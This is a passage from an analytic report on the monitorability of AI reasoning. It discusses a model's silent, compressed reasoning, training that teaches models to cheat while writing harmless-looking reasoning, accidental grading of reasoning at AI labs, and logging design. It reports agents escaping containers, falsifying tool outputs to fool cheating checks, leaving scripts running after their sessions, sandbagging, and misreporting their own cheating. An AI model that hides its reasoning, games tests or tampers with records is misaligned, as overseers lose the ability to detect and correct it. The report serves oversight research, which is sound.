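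This last explanation seems the most useful for understanding why the effect reversed within OpenAI's own models. But the training environments changed over the same period, so the correlation doesn't show which was responsible. An encouraging result from a small model trained on mathematics may therefore not hold for a large agent with more varied training.

### Astra's results with actual monitors

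OpenAI also used the test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* to measure how well monitors could work out what Astra had done. The score is the share of relevant cases that a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly does not flag. In these tests, nobody told the model to avoid detection.

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
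| Reasoning only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and it more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI set both models to medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less and scored lower on almost every test. Much of the difference disappeared in texts of equal length, but in practice a monitor has only the text the model wrote.

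In two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. OpenAI had deliberately changed the task in a way that shifted Astra's answers. But the reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the change, so the monitor could not easily detect the change's influence.

Wording caused some of the difficulty in another test, which gave the models coding tasks they could not complete honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the rule, while Astra often presented the same kind of workaround as normal code organisation. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, though not necessarily deliberate.

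The improvement in monitoring actions was partly real, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. On another test, however, Astra scored better only because it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at concealing confidential figures from the monitor.

In tests that instructed models to evade detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate underperformance on one set of questions, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In separate sabotage tests, the strongest monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing.

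UK AISI examined Astra's written reasoning and found it more compressed than that of its predecessors. Evaluators could generally understand it, but unclear phrases had become more frequent, and they expected more context to explain only some of them. Outsiders who rely on summaries of the reasoning had less to examine, because up to 80% of the summaries were missing in some long simulated cyber tasks. UK AISI did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

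Astra's results fit the wider decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that a recent incident of unintended behaviour happened during the institute's own testing, so overseers are losing the ability to monitor models when they already have incidents to investigate.

### Four explanations for Astra's decline

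OpenAI's preferred explanation for the decline is general capability. Korbak, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributes it to a jump in intelligence. The link between perplexity and silent reasoning supports this explanation, as does the correlation between silent reasoning and controllability. The commentary accepts that capability explains part of the decline but argues that the change was too large for capability to explain all of it. Its informal extrapolation from Astra's general abilities gives a no-CoT horizon of about 5 to 9 minutes, compared with the reported 30.9, though contamination could account for some of the difference.

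Architecture could also account for some of the increase from 5–9 minutes to 30.9. Experiments on open models, cited earlier, gave a rough estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do silently. At that rate, the increase would take about 1.8 to 2.6 doublings, or 1.6 to 2 times as many layers. OpenAI has stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so Astra could have that many more layers than its immediate predecessors. This calculation shows only that the effect of architecture could be large enough to matter.

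In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the change in controllability. This is more plausible than claiming that architecture has no effect on silent reasoning, because Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, while its architecture presumably stayed the same. Architecture could have made that training more effective, but something in the training must have produced the increase.

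Another possibility is that Astra learned about monitoring from its training data. The internet now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning, and a model trained on them could learn what overseers look for. According to the commentary, Astra's monitorability fell most in tests where candid reasoning might count against it, such as those involving destructive actions.

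One of the models Bakker and Anwar tried to repair had become less monitorable through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. This is some evidence that documents can have such an effect, but fine-tuning on a concentrated set of documents is different from training on articles scattered through a huge pretraining collection. The pattern in Astra's results is also ambiguous, because the tests differ in how much reasoning they require as well as in how incriminating the reasoning would be.

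The remaining explanation is that some reward influenced the reasoning without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning, but this doesn't rule out indirect pressure, for instance from rewards on messages that resemble the reasoning. According to the commentary, Anthropic accidentally applied pressure to its models' reasoning, so a developer may do this despite intending not to. The rise during reinforcement learning is consistent with this explanation, but also with ordinary learning from more varied tasks.

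General capability probably contributed to both changes, since it correlates so consistently with them. The evidence is too weak to say how much the other three causes contributed. If capability fully explains both changes, developers could preserve written reasoning only by giving up some of the capability they are trying to build. The other causes would give them something specific to change.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

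OpenAI could train a set of smaller models with the same recipe, changing one factor at a time. Evaluators would test every model before, during and after reinforcement learning. They would use newly written mathematics problems to avoid contamination and compare controllability at equal lengths. They would also include pairs of tasks that need equally hard reasoning, where the reasoning would look incriminating in only one of the two.

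| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Amount of pretraining | Silent reasoning and controllability rise together as perplexity falls |
| Architecture | Looped or ordinary layers, with perplexity held equal | The looped model can do more silently |
| Descriptions of monitoring | Remove these documents from one model's training data | The filtered model omits less on incriminating tasks but reasons equally well silently |
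| Undetected pressure | Remove rewards on text that resembles the reasoning | Controllability rises less during reinforcement learning |

The models should also cover combinations of these factors, because their effects may not simply add up. For example, extra depth might make little difference until reinforcement learning teaches a model to use it. With two settings for each factor, covering every combination would take 16 training runs. A company could start with fewer runs and add the combinations that look most informative.

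Testing Astra's saved checkpoints would be a cheaper first step. If the base model already had most of the increase in silent reasoning, the cause would be pretraining or architecture. If the increase appeared later, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause. Checkpoints cannot separate the effects of pretraining data and architecture, though, because both were in place from the beginning. Small models are also limited as evidence, because the effect of reinforcement learning can reverse from one model to another, as the change in OpenAI's results between March and September shows.

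### What it would take to make models write again

The easiest remedy is to change a setting so that the model runs at a higher reasoning effort. Astra's longer texts were mostly about as easy to monitor as GPT-5.6 Sol's texts of the same length. However, higher effort makes each task slower and more expensive, and it didn't close the gap in the two tests described above. Asking the model to be more open doesn't seem to work. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be more monitorable on impossible coding tasks, monitors did not catch more of its cheating.

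A developer can also refuse to offer a mode without reasoning, and OpenAI has no current plans to make that mode available for Astra. This prevents users from turning off the written reasoning, but it can't ensure that the model writes anything useful in it.

Undoing changes from reinforcement learning requires repeating post-training. The developer could return to a checkpoint from before controllability rose and train again with different tasks or data, but the model would lose any other skills it had learned since. OpenAI, which has full access to Astra, is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in future training runs, so it does not yet have an established fix.

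The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar propose would avoid starting that stage again. It rewards reasoning C for having high mutual information with the model's output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after. If the model decides silently and then writes something irrelevant, the difference is close to zero. The method uses no monitor and no labelled examples of misconduct. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning of models that nobody had deliberately degraded. However, reasoning can predict an answer without explaining it, for instance by stating the answer early, so a developer would need to check that the text also reveals why the model acted.

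Post-training of this kind can get a model to write out its reasoning again, but the model can still reason without writing. Silent reasoning that comes from a better base model is the hardest change to undo. In principle, the developer would have to repeat pretraining, but a new base model trained to the same perplexity would probably have the same ability. The developer would therefore have to accept a model that predicts text less well, or use an older one for the tasks where overseers most need to read the reasoning.

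## Training against monitors

Models can come to reveal less in their written reasoning even when nobody rewards or reads it. The risk grows when developers use a monitor during training. If the monitor catches a model cheating, the developer's obvious next step is to lower the model's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The model may then stop cheating, or it may keep cheating but write reasoning that no longer triggers the alarm. The second outcome is a form of obfuscation, in which reasoning or internal states look harmless to a monitor while the unwanted behaviour continues.

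### Two ways to avoid an alarm

In reinforcement learning, a rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its actions and its reward. Suppose a developer trains a coding model with the reward

R = T − λA

Here T is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, A is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose also that the task is hard. The model solves it honestly 30% of the time, but it can exploit a flaw in the tests 90% of the time. With λ = 1, the averages might be:

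| Policy | Task reward | Chance of an alarm | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.30 | 2% | 0.28 |
| Cheating, with the plan written out | 0.90 | 90% | 0.00 |
| Cheating, with harmless-looking reasoning | 0.90 | 5% | 0.85 |

Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating earn 0.90, so the model gains nothing by hiding its plan. With the penalty, open cheating earns nothing and concealed cheating earns three times as much as honest work. A larger penalty hardly helps, because concealed cheating stays ahead of honest work as long as

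λ × (0.05 − 0.02) < 0.90 − 0.30

which is true for any λ below 20. Above that, false alarms cost honest attempts so much that their average reward is negative, and a model that gives up immediately does better than either.

If the model could solve the task honestly 95% of the time, honest work would earn the highest reward, 0.93. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't yet do and the monitor can't fully check. It also depends on what the model tries, since training can't reward concealment that never occurs in a rollout. But a model that already cheats can avoid the penalty just by changing what it writes, while to succeed honestly it would need a skill it lacks.

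### OpenAI's experiment and later replications

In 2025 an OpenAI team led by Bowen Baker tested this on reasoning models that could earn reward on coding tasks by getting around the unit tests. The team prompted a less capable language model to act as the monitor. It caught more cheating when it read the models' reasoning than when it saw only their actions, because the models often wrote down what they intended to do. When the team made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the models learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who include several members of Baker's team, cite the experiment as a reason to expect that grading a model's reasoning makes it a less faithful account of the model's decisions.

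Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, repeated the test on three tasks, each with a built-in way to cheat. In the first, a model wrote code and saw two of the three tests, so it could write code that passed only those two. The second accepted any negative number as the answer to a hard maths problem. In the third, the model had to translate a theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the reward required only that the translation compile, so a meaningless statement would pass. The models and the monitor each had about seven billion parameters.

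On the coding task, the penalty reduced cheating for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. The model then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. On the other two tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when its verdict didn't affect the reward, and the penalty made it fall further. But cheating grew more slowly with the penalty than without it. A developer would have seen fewer alarms, with no easy way to tell how much of the drop came from less cheating and how much from cheating the monitor missed.

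In one example, the model worked through a problem about melting snowballs and concluded that half of the smaller one remained, but answered −50. The monitor, which read only the problem and the reasoning, classified the attempt as genuine. Such a mismatch can arise without any pressure to hide something. If every negative number earns full reward, the reasoning no longer affects the score, so training doesn't keep it consistent with the answer.

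Anwar and colleagues also had another model rate the legibility and completeness of the models' reasoning after training, each from 0 to 4. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case. On the coding task, completeness rose from 0.81 to 1.67 when they added the penalty, although the monitor did worse. Clear and detailed reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a monitor still works, and developers need to test the monitor on known misconduct.

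These experiments made cheating more likely than it would normally be. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned the coding model on examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, and wrote instructions for the maths task that hinted at the flaw. The results show what training does to a model that has found a way to cheat, but provide little evidence about how often a commercial model would find one.

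Ordinary training settings can also affect whether a model's reasoning reveals its cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them. The models learned to do so anyway. One run included a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a model's behaviour drifts from that of the starting model. That model cheated with reasoning that didn't match its output, while a model trained without the penalty cheated openly. Perhaps the starting model would rarely have written out a plan to cheat, so the penalty discouraged stating the plan more than carrying it out. This comparison covers only two runs, so the effect needs further research.

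### Training against activation probes

Developers can also penalize a model based on a probe that reads its activations. This would be attractive if models could disguise their words but not their internal states. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports on models trained against such probes with reinforcement learning. The models' activations changed enough to lower the score of a probe that stayed fixed during training.

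The researchers then mixed examples of the new behaviour into the data for training a probe. Detection stopped improving once those examples made up 5% of the data, so a new probe needs relatively few of them to reach its best performance. But an overseer has to find the examples first, and the old probe is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to evade it. The overseer would need another source of evidence, such as a record of the model's actions. If the developer then added the new probe to the reward as well, the model could adapt again.

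### Length, style and spillover

Developers often reward models for keeping their reasoning short because long reasoning is expensive, and this puts pressure on the reasoning even when no monitor is involved in training. In a longer version of their paper, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty that applied when its answers were correct. On difficult science questions, median reasoning fell from 886 to 256 tokens and accuracy barely changed. The rating for whether the reasoning contained the steps needed to reach the answer fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while legibility hardly changed. The model had dropped steps that a monitor might need, and a developer looking only at its test scores would not have noticed.

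Rules about style can have a similar effect. For example, rewarding a model for reasoning that contains no offensive content gives it a reason to leave out a harmful intention. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that the company wants to avoid this because reinforcement learning is supposed to teach a reasoning model that its chain of thought is a private space where it won't be punished. A chat model that thinks step by step in its answer, by contrast, has to be helpful and harmless throughout.

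Rewards on the final answer can undermine that separation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes answers more polite or cautious can also change the reasoning, an effect researchers call spillover. Korbak and colleagues also describe a less direct effect. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, they may give higher ratings when the reasoning is pleasant. A reward model trained on those ratings can pass that preference on, even if its input never includes the reasoning.

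Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, suspects that spillover matters more than direct grading at Anthropic. He estimates that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He attributes this largely to the models not clearly separating their reasoning from their answers and sometimes thinking in the answer itself. If this informed guess is right, hiding the reasoning from every grader would leave much of the pressure on it in place.

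Training pressure on a model's reasoning can also affect later models. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model early on with transcripts from previous models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Mythos Preview could therefore have inherited this habit even though Anthropic no longer used those incentives.

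### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have tried to withhold reasoning from their graders, and both have sometimes failed. A large training run uses many environments, each with its own code for passing rollouts to a grader, and a mistake in any of that code can expose the reasoning to the grader.

OpenAI found its errors by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect automatically when graders receive a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the findings, which OpenAI had shared in draft. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently preventing training pressure on reasoning, so even specialists who study these models closely had missed the errors.

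Anthropic exposed models' reasoning to graders or reward code in several separate incidents. Some of Claude Opus 4's reasoning reached graders, apparently because the company's priorities on preventing this were unclear. A later error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a larger error, which let reward code read reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

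Further analysis then revealed more leaks. The table combines OpenAI's figure with the revised estimates in Anthropic's August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) quotes the revised estimates and treats them as lower bounds.

| Model | Share of training rollouts in which a grader could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5%, possibly of only part of the training |
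| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim for less than 0.1%.

The companies reached different conclusions about the damage. OpenAI judged a substantial effect unlikely because its graders gave similar rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and its monitorability score on the test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant during that training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

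In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate had risen from about 0% to 3.8% in transcripts with long reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the leaks had substantially damaged monitorability, though it had found no sign that the reasoning was less faithful. The rise on SHADE-Arena is weak evidence about the cause, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and more capable models tend to have more control over what they write.

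### Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's evidence

The review mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the company's evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have raised about the risk of deploying the models. A large effect on the graders would have been easy to measure, and OpenAI found none.

A small effect could still matter. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of cases, because small changes to the wording of the grader's instructions also changed its verdicts. Redwood Research describes a scenario that would fit all the published evidence, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the rollouts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 rollouts in a million across the training (Redwood's own figure is ten times too high).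 The model could learn not to mention the goal and otherwise reason exactly as before, so its monitorability score wouldn't change.

Whether so little pressure is enough depends on the scale of training. Redwood Research assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion to its strength. If the reasoning's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's overall variation, then a billion rollouts would change the reasoning about as much as 100,000 rollouts in which only the reasoning affected the reward. OpenAI treats the amount of its reinforcement learning as a trade secret, so outsiders can't do this calculation for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In some OpenAI experiments, various amounts of pressure failed to change particular features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model. But those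 features may respond to pressure at a different rate from rare admissions of a harmful goal.

Redwood Research puts the chance that the error suppressed such admissions at roughly 3%. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch the model planning a damaging action. The larger loss would be an early warning of a problem with the model that the developer could have investigated before any harm occurred.

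Better checks would have taken little work. Redwood Research suggests that someone at Anthropic could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier error in Opus 4.6, so a developer also needs an automated test, such as one that changes only the reasoning in a rollout and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

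### Training that makes reasoning more informative

Korbak and colleagues accept that some training on reasoning may be worth a loss of visibility, and add that such training could help people supervise work whose results are hard to judge. This leaves open which rewards improve the reasoning without teaching the model to hide things.

Anwar and colleagues tested one candidate that rewards a model when the monitor is right, rather than when it flags nothing. A rollout earns +1 if the monitor's verdict is correct and −1 if it is wrong. In the coding example above, adding this to R would bring honest work to 1.24 and open cheating to 0.80, while concealed cheating would fall to −0.05. However, the method requires knowing which rollouts really were cheating. A developer who knew that could penalise the cheating directly, so the method is mainly useful as a standard for comparison.

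Their main proposal needs no such labels. It rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, the quantity behind the repair method that Bakker and Anwar described in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. An attempt with reasoning C and output Y scores

ln p(Y | C) − ln [average of p(Y | C′) over all 16 attempts]

where C′ is the reasoning from each attempt in turn. If the model gives its output a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2 on average across the 16, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the output would be just as likely after any of the other attempts' reasoning, the score is 0. An answer of −50 after an argument for one half would probably score close to 0, because the argument did nothing to make −50 more likely. The developer adjusts the score for the length of the output, scales and caps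 it, and adds it to the other rewards.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will learn what it needs to know. Let M be the fact of whether an output is misconduct. For a given prompt, the information divides into two parts:

I(C; Y) = I(C; M) + I(C; Y | M)

The first part is information about misconduct, and the second is all other information about the output. For example, reasoning could reveal the name of every function in a program without revealing that the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(C; M)) over what it could infer from the prompt alone. If I(C; M), the information about misconduct, is 0.02 units, the limit is 20 percentage points. They also prove that the reward helps if training only adds information to the reasoning, but real training may remove some.

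In the experiments, the reward worked well even with the penalty for alarms still in place. During training, cheating disappeared from the coding task and never took hold in maths. It fell on the Lean task but did not stop. The monitor's final accuracy on the coding and maths tasks was close to that of the version trained with true labels.

A model could also try to game this reward, for example by repeating its answer throughout its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B how the score worked and how someone might exploit it. The share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26%, but another model judged only 1.1% to be deliberate attempts at gaming. The average score rose only slightly. Repetition adds little to the score when the other attempts reach the same answer, since their reasoning predicts it too. More capable models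 might find a more effective way to game the score.

### Three repaired models

To repair a model whose reasoning is already less monitorable, the developer drops the task reward and trains with

mutual-information score − β × change in the output

The last term compares the model's outputs with those of the damaged starting model, to keep its behaviour from drifting, and β sets how strongly. Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models:

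| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before damage | After damage | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on long reasoning | Combined legibility and completeness | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Penalty for alarms on the coding task | Monitor accuracy | About 79% | Lower | About 79% |
| Documents describing a monitor | Monitor accuracy | 97.8% | 72.8% | 100% |

In the first case, the repair brought back much of the length that the penalty had removed. Median reasoning length rose from 256 to 598 tokens, still a third below the original model's. A larger β kept the median at 341 tokens but restored less, with a score of 0.86.

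The third model was a customer-support agent for an imaginary company. Some of its training documents described a policy of concealing product defects, and others described a monitor that looked for such concealment. None of the documents showed the model how to disguise its reasoning, yet it denied known defects in 76% of test cases and avoided mentioning them in its reasoning. After 200 steps of repair, it disclosed the defect every time.

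The repairs changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. After its repair, the coding model cheated less than it had before reinforcement learning, even though nothing in the repair penalised cheating. This may be because its reasoning still described an honest solution, and the repair made its output follow its reasoning more closely. This helps a developer who wants a safer model, but an investigator who wants to know why the damaged model cheated would be studying a model that no longer behaves the same way.

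In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-32B to say when it suspected it was being tested. The share of reasoning that mentioned a test rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with one value of β but fell to 7.2% with another. The model also became much less willing to carry out harmful requests. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the training exposed suspicions the model already had or changed its behaviour more broadly. The repair of the support agent was also tested only on the same kind of scenarios as those used in training.

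### Monitors kept out of training

The simplest way to keep a monitor informative is never to train against it. Anthropic compares its approach to keeping test data separate from training data in machine learning, with monitoring and audits as the test set. When these reveal a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source. If the held-out monitor later stops detecting the problem, the improvement is more likely to be real.

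After Mythos Preview behaved badly in early internal use, for instance, Anthropic built new training environments that penalised actions such as taking access rights without permission and gave no reward for finishing the task. This removes T from the earlier formula, so covert misconduct earns no more reward than good behaviour.

Anthropic also measured how much feedback helps a model evade its training monitor. The monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic cheats. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the cheats that the monitor caught reliably. With one attempt each, none fell below the threshold for a serious alert. With up to 50 attempts each and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because its models never receive that feedback, which is true only as long as the monitor's verdicts stay out of training.

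Even if a monitor is kept out of the reward, using it to choose which model to release can favor covert cheating. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate models, of which six cheat openly, three behave well and one cheats covertly. The monitor flags the six open cheaters, and the developer releases one of the other four at random. Compared with choosing at random from all ten, this raises the chance of releasing a well-behaved model from 30% to 75%, but it also raises the chance of releasing the covert cheater from 10% to 25%. This selection effect is still much weaker than that of a penalty during training, because the developer can only choose among models that already exist, while reinforcement learning can turn an open cheater into a covert one over thousands of small steps.

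The pressure grows if the developer repeats the process, for example by changing the training recipe until the alarms stop. Korbak and colleagues warn of a similar effect when developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in training environments, since the flaws that survive are those that models exploit without revealing it in their reasoning. Filtering training examples has the same effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it removed some transcripts of earlier models from its training data using filters that had access to the reasoning, so any misconduct that remained was more likely to be the kind that didn't show in the reasoning.

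Companies also want monitors that can react during training, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches reinforcement learning environments, which the company modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. But stopping a rollout can act as a penalty. If a stopped rollout receives no reward, the model has the same reason to avoid triggering the monitor as if the developer had written λ into the reward.

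### The cost of undoing the pressure

A developer can remove reasoning from a grader's input by changing a setting, but this only protects later training, because the model keeps what it has already learned. The developer can also change a setting to try a different monitor. If the model has begun to use words in private ways, Anwar and colleagues show that a copy of the model should in theory misread its reasoning less than any outside monitor would. The copy could still judge badly, or share whatever tendency led the original to misbehave.

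Changing the model requires repeating some post-training. The mutual-information stage took 200 to 500 steps in the experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, which is very little compared with training a leading model. A more thorough remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the mistake. Anthropic did this after a different error, when a bug in one dataset taught an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave. It noticed the bug early, so it lost relatively little work. Several of the grading errors were discovered only after the models were finished, when going back would have meant repeating much more work.

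Reversing the effects of training against a monitor takes even more work once other models have learned from the affected one. A developer would have to find its transcripts in later training data, replace them and retrain every model that used them. If the transcripts had entered a pretraining dataset, the developer might have to repeat pretraining.

If a grader discouraged a model from mentioning a harmful goal, the developer can't know what the model would otherwise have written. The best available comparison comes from retraining the old checkpoint with a corrected grader, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant. This is possible only if the developer has kept the checkpoint, the training data and the exact grader settings.

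## Tool interfaces and logs

Training can distort a model's reasoning and activations. Software can record an agent's actions without relying on the model's cooperation, so these records are a useful check on what the model writes. But developers usually decide where to record and what to keep when they connect the model to its tools, and some common designs leave very little to examine.

### One refund, recorded in four places

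Suppose a shop's customer-service agent decides to refund €40. The model writes a tool call with the order number and the amount. The scaffolding reads the call, checks that the agent may issue refunds, and passes the request to the refund tool. The tool converts the amount to cents and sends a request to a payment company, which moves the money. The model then receives a confirmation as text.

| Where software can make a record | What it can contain | What it leaves out |
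|---|---|---|
| The model's call | What the model asked for, and any reasoning it wrote first | Whether anything happened |
| The scaffolding | The time, the permission check, any human approval, and what passed to and from the tool | What the tool did |
| The tool | The commands it ran and the requests it sent | Whether the outside system acted on them |
| The outside system | What actually changed | Which agent caused the change, and why |

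Now suppose the customer receives €4,000. The model's transcript contains a request for €40 and the reply "refund complete". The scaffolding's log shows that, after a recent update, the scaffolding converted €40 to 4,000 cents before passing the amount on. The tool's log shows that the tool treated the 4,000 as euros and converted it to cents again. An investigator who compares these logs can find the error in minutes. With only the transcript, the company might retrain a model that did nothing wrong.

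Comparing logs is much easier if the scaffolding gives each call an identifier that every later system copies into its own records. The scaffolding should also write one entry before the tool starts and another when it finishes. If the system crashes in between, the first entry still shows that the agent attempted the action.

### What disappears behind an interface

When a tool runs on another company's server, the developer sees only the request and the response. A hosted search tool might return five passages without listing the pages it rejected, and its operator might change the ranking method overnight. If it does, an investigator who repeats the search a month later is testing a different tool. The developer can ask the operator to log the steps and the software version under the call's identifier, but usually has to settle this in the contract before anything goes wrong.

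Scripts cause a similar loss within the developer's own systems. Instead of calling a tool 500 times, a model can write one script that makes all the calls and returns a summary. This saves money because the intermediate results never enter the prompt. But if the script checks 500 accounts, closes the inactive ones and prints "37 closed", the transcript contains the code and the total, but not which accounts were closed. If the tool logs every call it receives, overseers can find out which ones they were without giving the model more tokens to read.

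A script can also keep running after the agent has moved on. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in the Hugging Face break-in installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The call that installed the script shows little about what the script did afterward. METR also found a message that an agent's background process had posted about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

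A sub-agent is an agent to which another agent delegates part of its work. It may do an hour's work and report only "all tests pass". If the developer keeps just the main agent's transcript, nobody can check whether the sub-agent fixed the code or rewrote the tests. The scaffolding should therefore save every sub-agent's transcript, together with the identifier of the agent that gave it the task. (If sub-agents report in vectors, even a complete set of transcripts has gaps.)

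Agents that delegate through improvised channels leave no such links. METR randomly sampled 30 of the agents in the Hugging Face incident and found that nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. To establish this, METR had to match messages on the agents' board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

Some model providers withhold the model's reasoning and instead return a summary, or an encrypted block that the customer sends back with the next request so that the model can continue its work. They do this partly to stop competitors from training models on the reasoning. The customer can store the encrypted block but can't read it, so after an incident the customer depends on the provider still having the key or a copy. Withheld reasoning also limits government evaluators. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model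 evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because the institute did not have full access to their reasoning.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The easiest record to obtain of an agent's actions is its own report. UK AISI tested how reliable such reports are by asking models whether they had done anything suspicious during cybersecurity tasks. Every model it examined had tried to cheat on some of the tasks. When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge this, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for each action how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the actions that counted as cheating.

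A record of what happened has to come from the runtime, the software that executes the call, because a model can report only the information it receives. In the refund example, even a perfectly honest agent would report that it had refunded €40.

Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and outputs as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. Rein acknowledges that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents left a great deal of evidence but also worked out how to falsify some of it, which supports both points.

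The agents were trying to solve tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in software. They wanted to fool the program they thought would check their transcripts for cheating. On 9 July, one agent showed the others how to add false text to the beginning of a command's output. By 11 July, agents could also suppress the real output, and later that morning they learned to run a different command from the one in the transcript. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST" and no pause.

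This worked because the agents had broken out of their containers, the isolated environments in which they were supposed to work, and into the surrounding virtual machine. There they could interfere with the process that handled tool calls. They could also edit log files inside their containers, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy. METR found no case up to 13 July in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the actual transcripts, but the transcripts still contained false results because the scaffolding had stored whatever the compromised machine sent it.

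OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's examples, which come from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a separate copy of the records, but the report does not describe one. METR's account is better documented. METR found at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls. These were easy to spot, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

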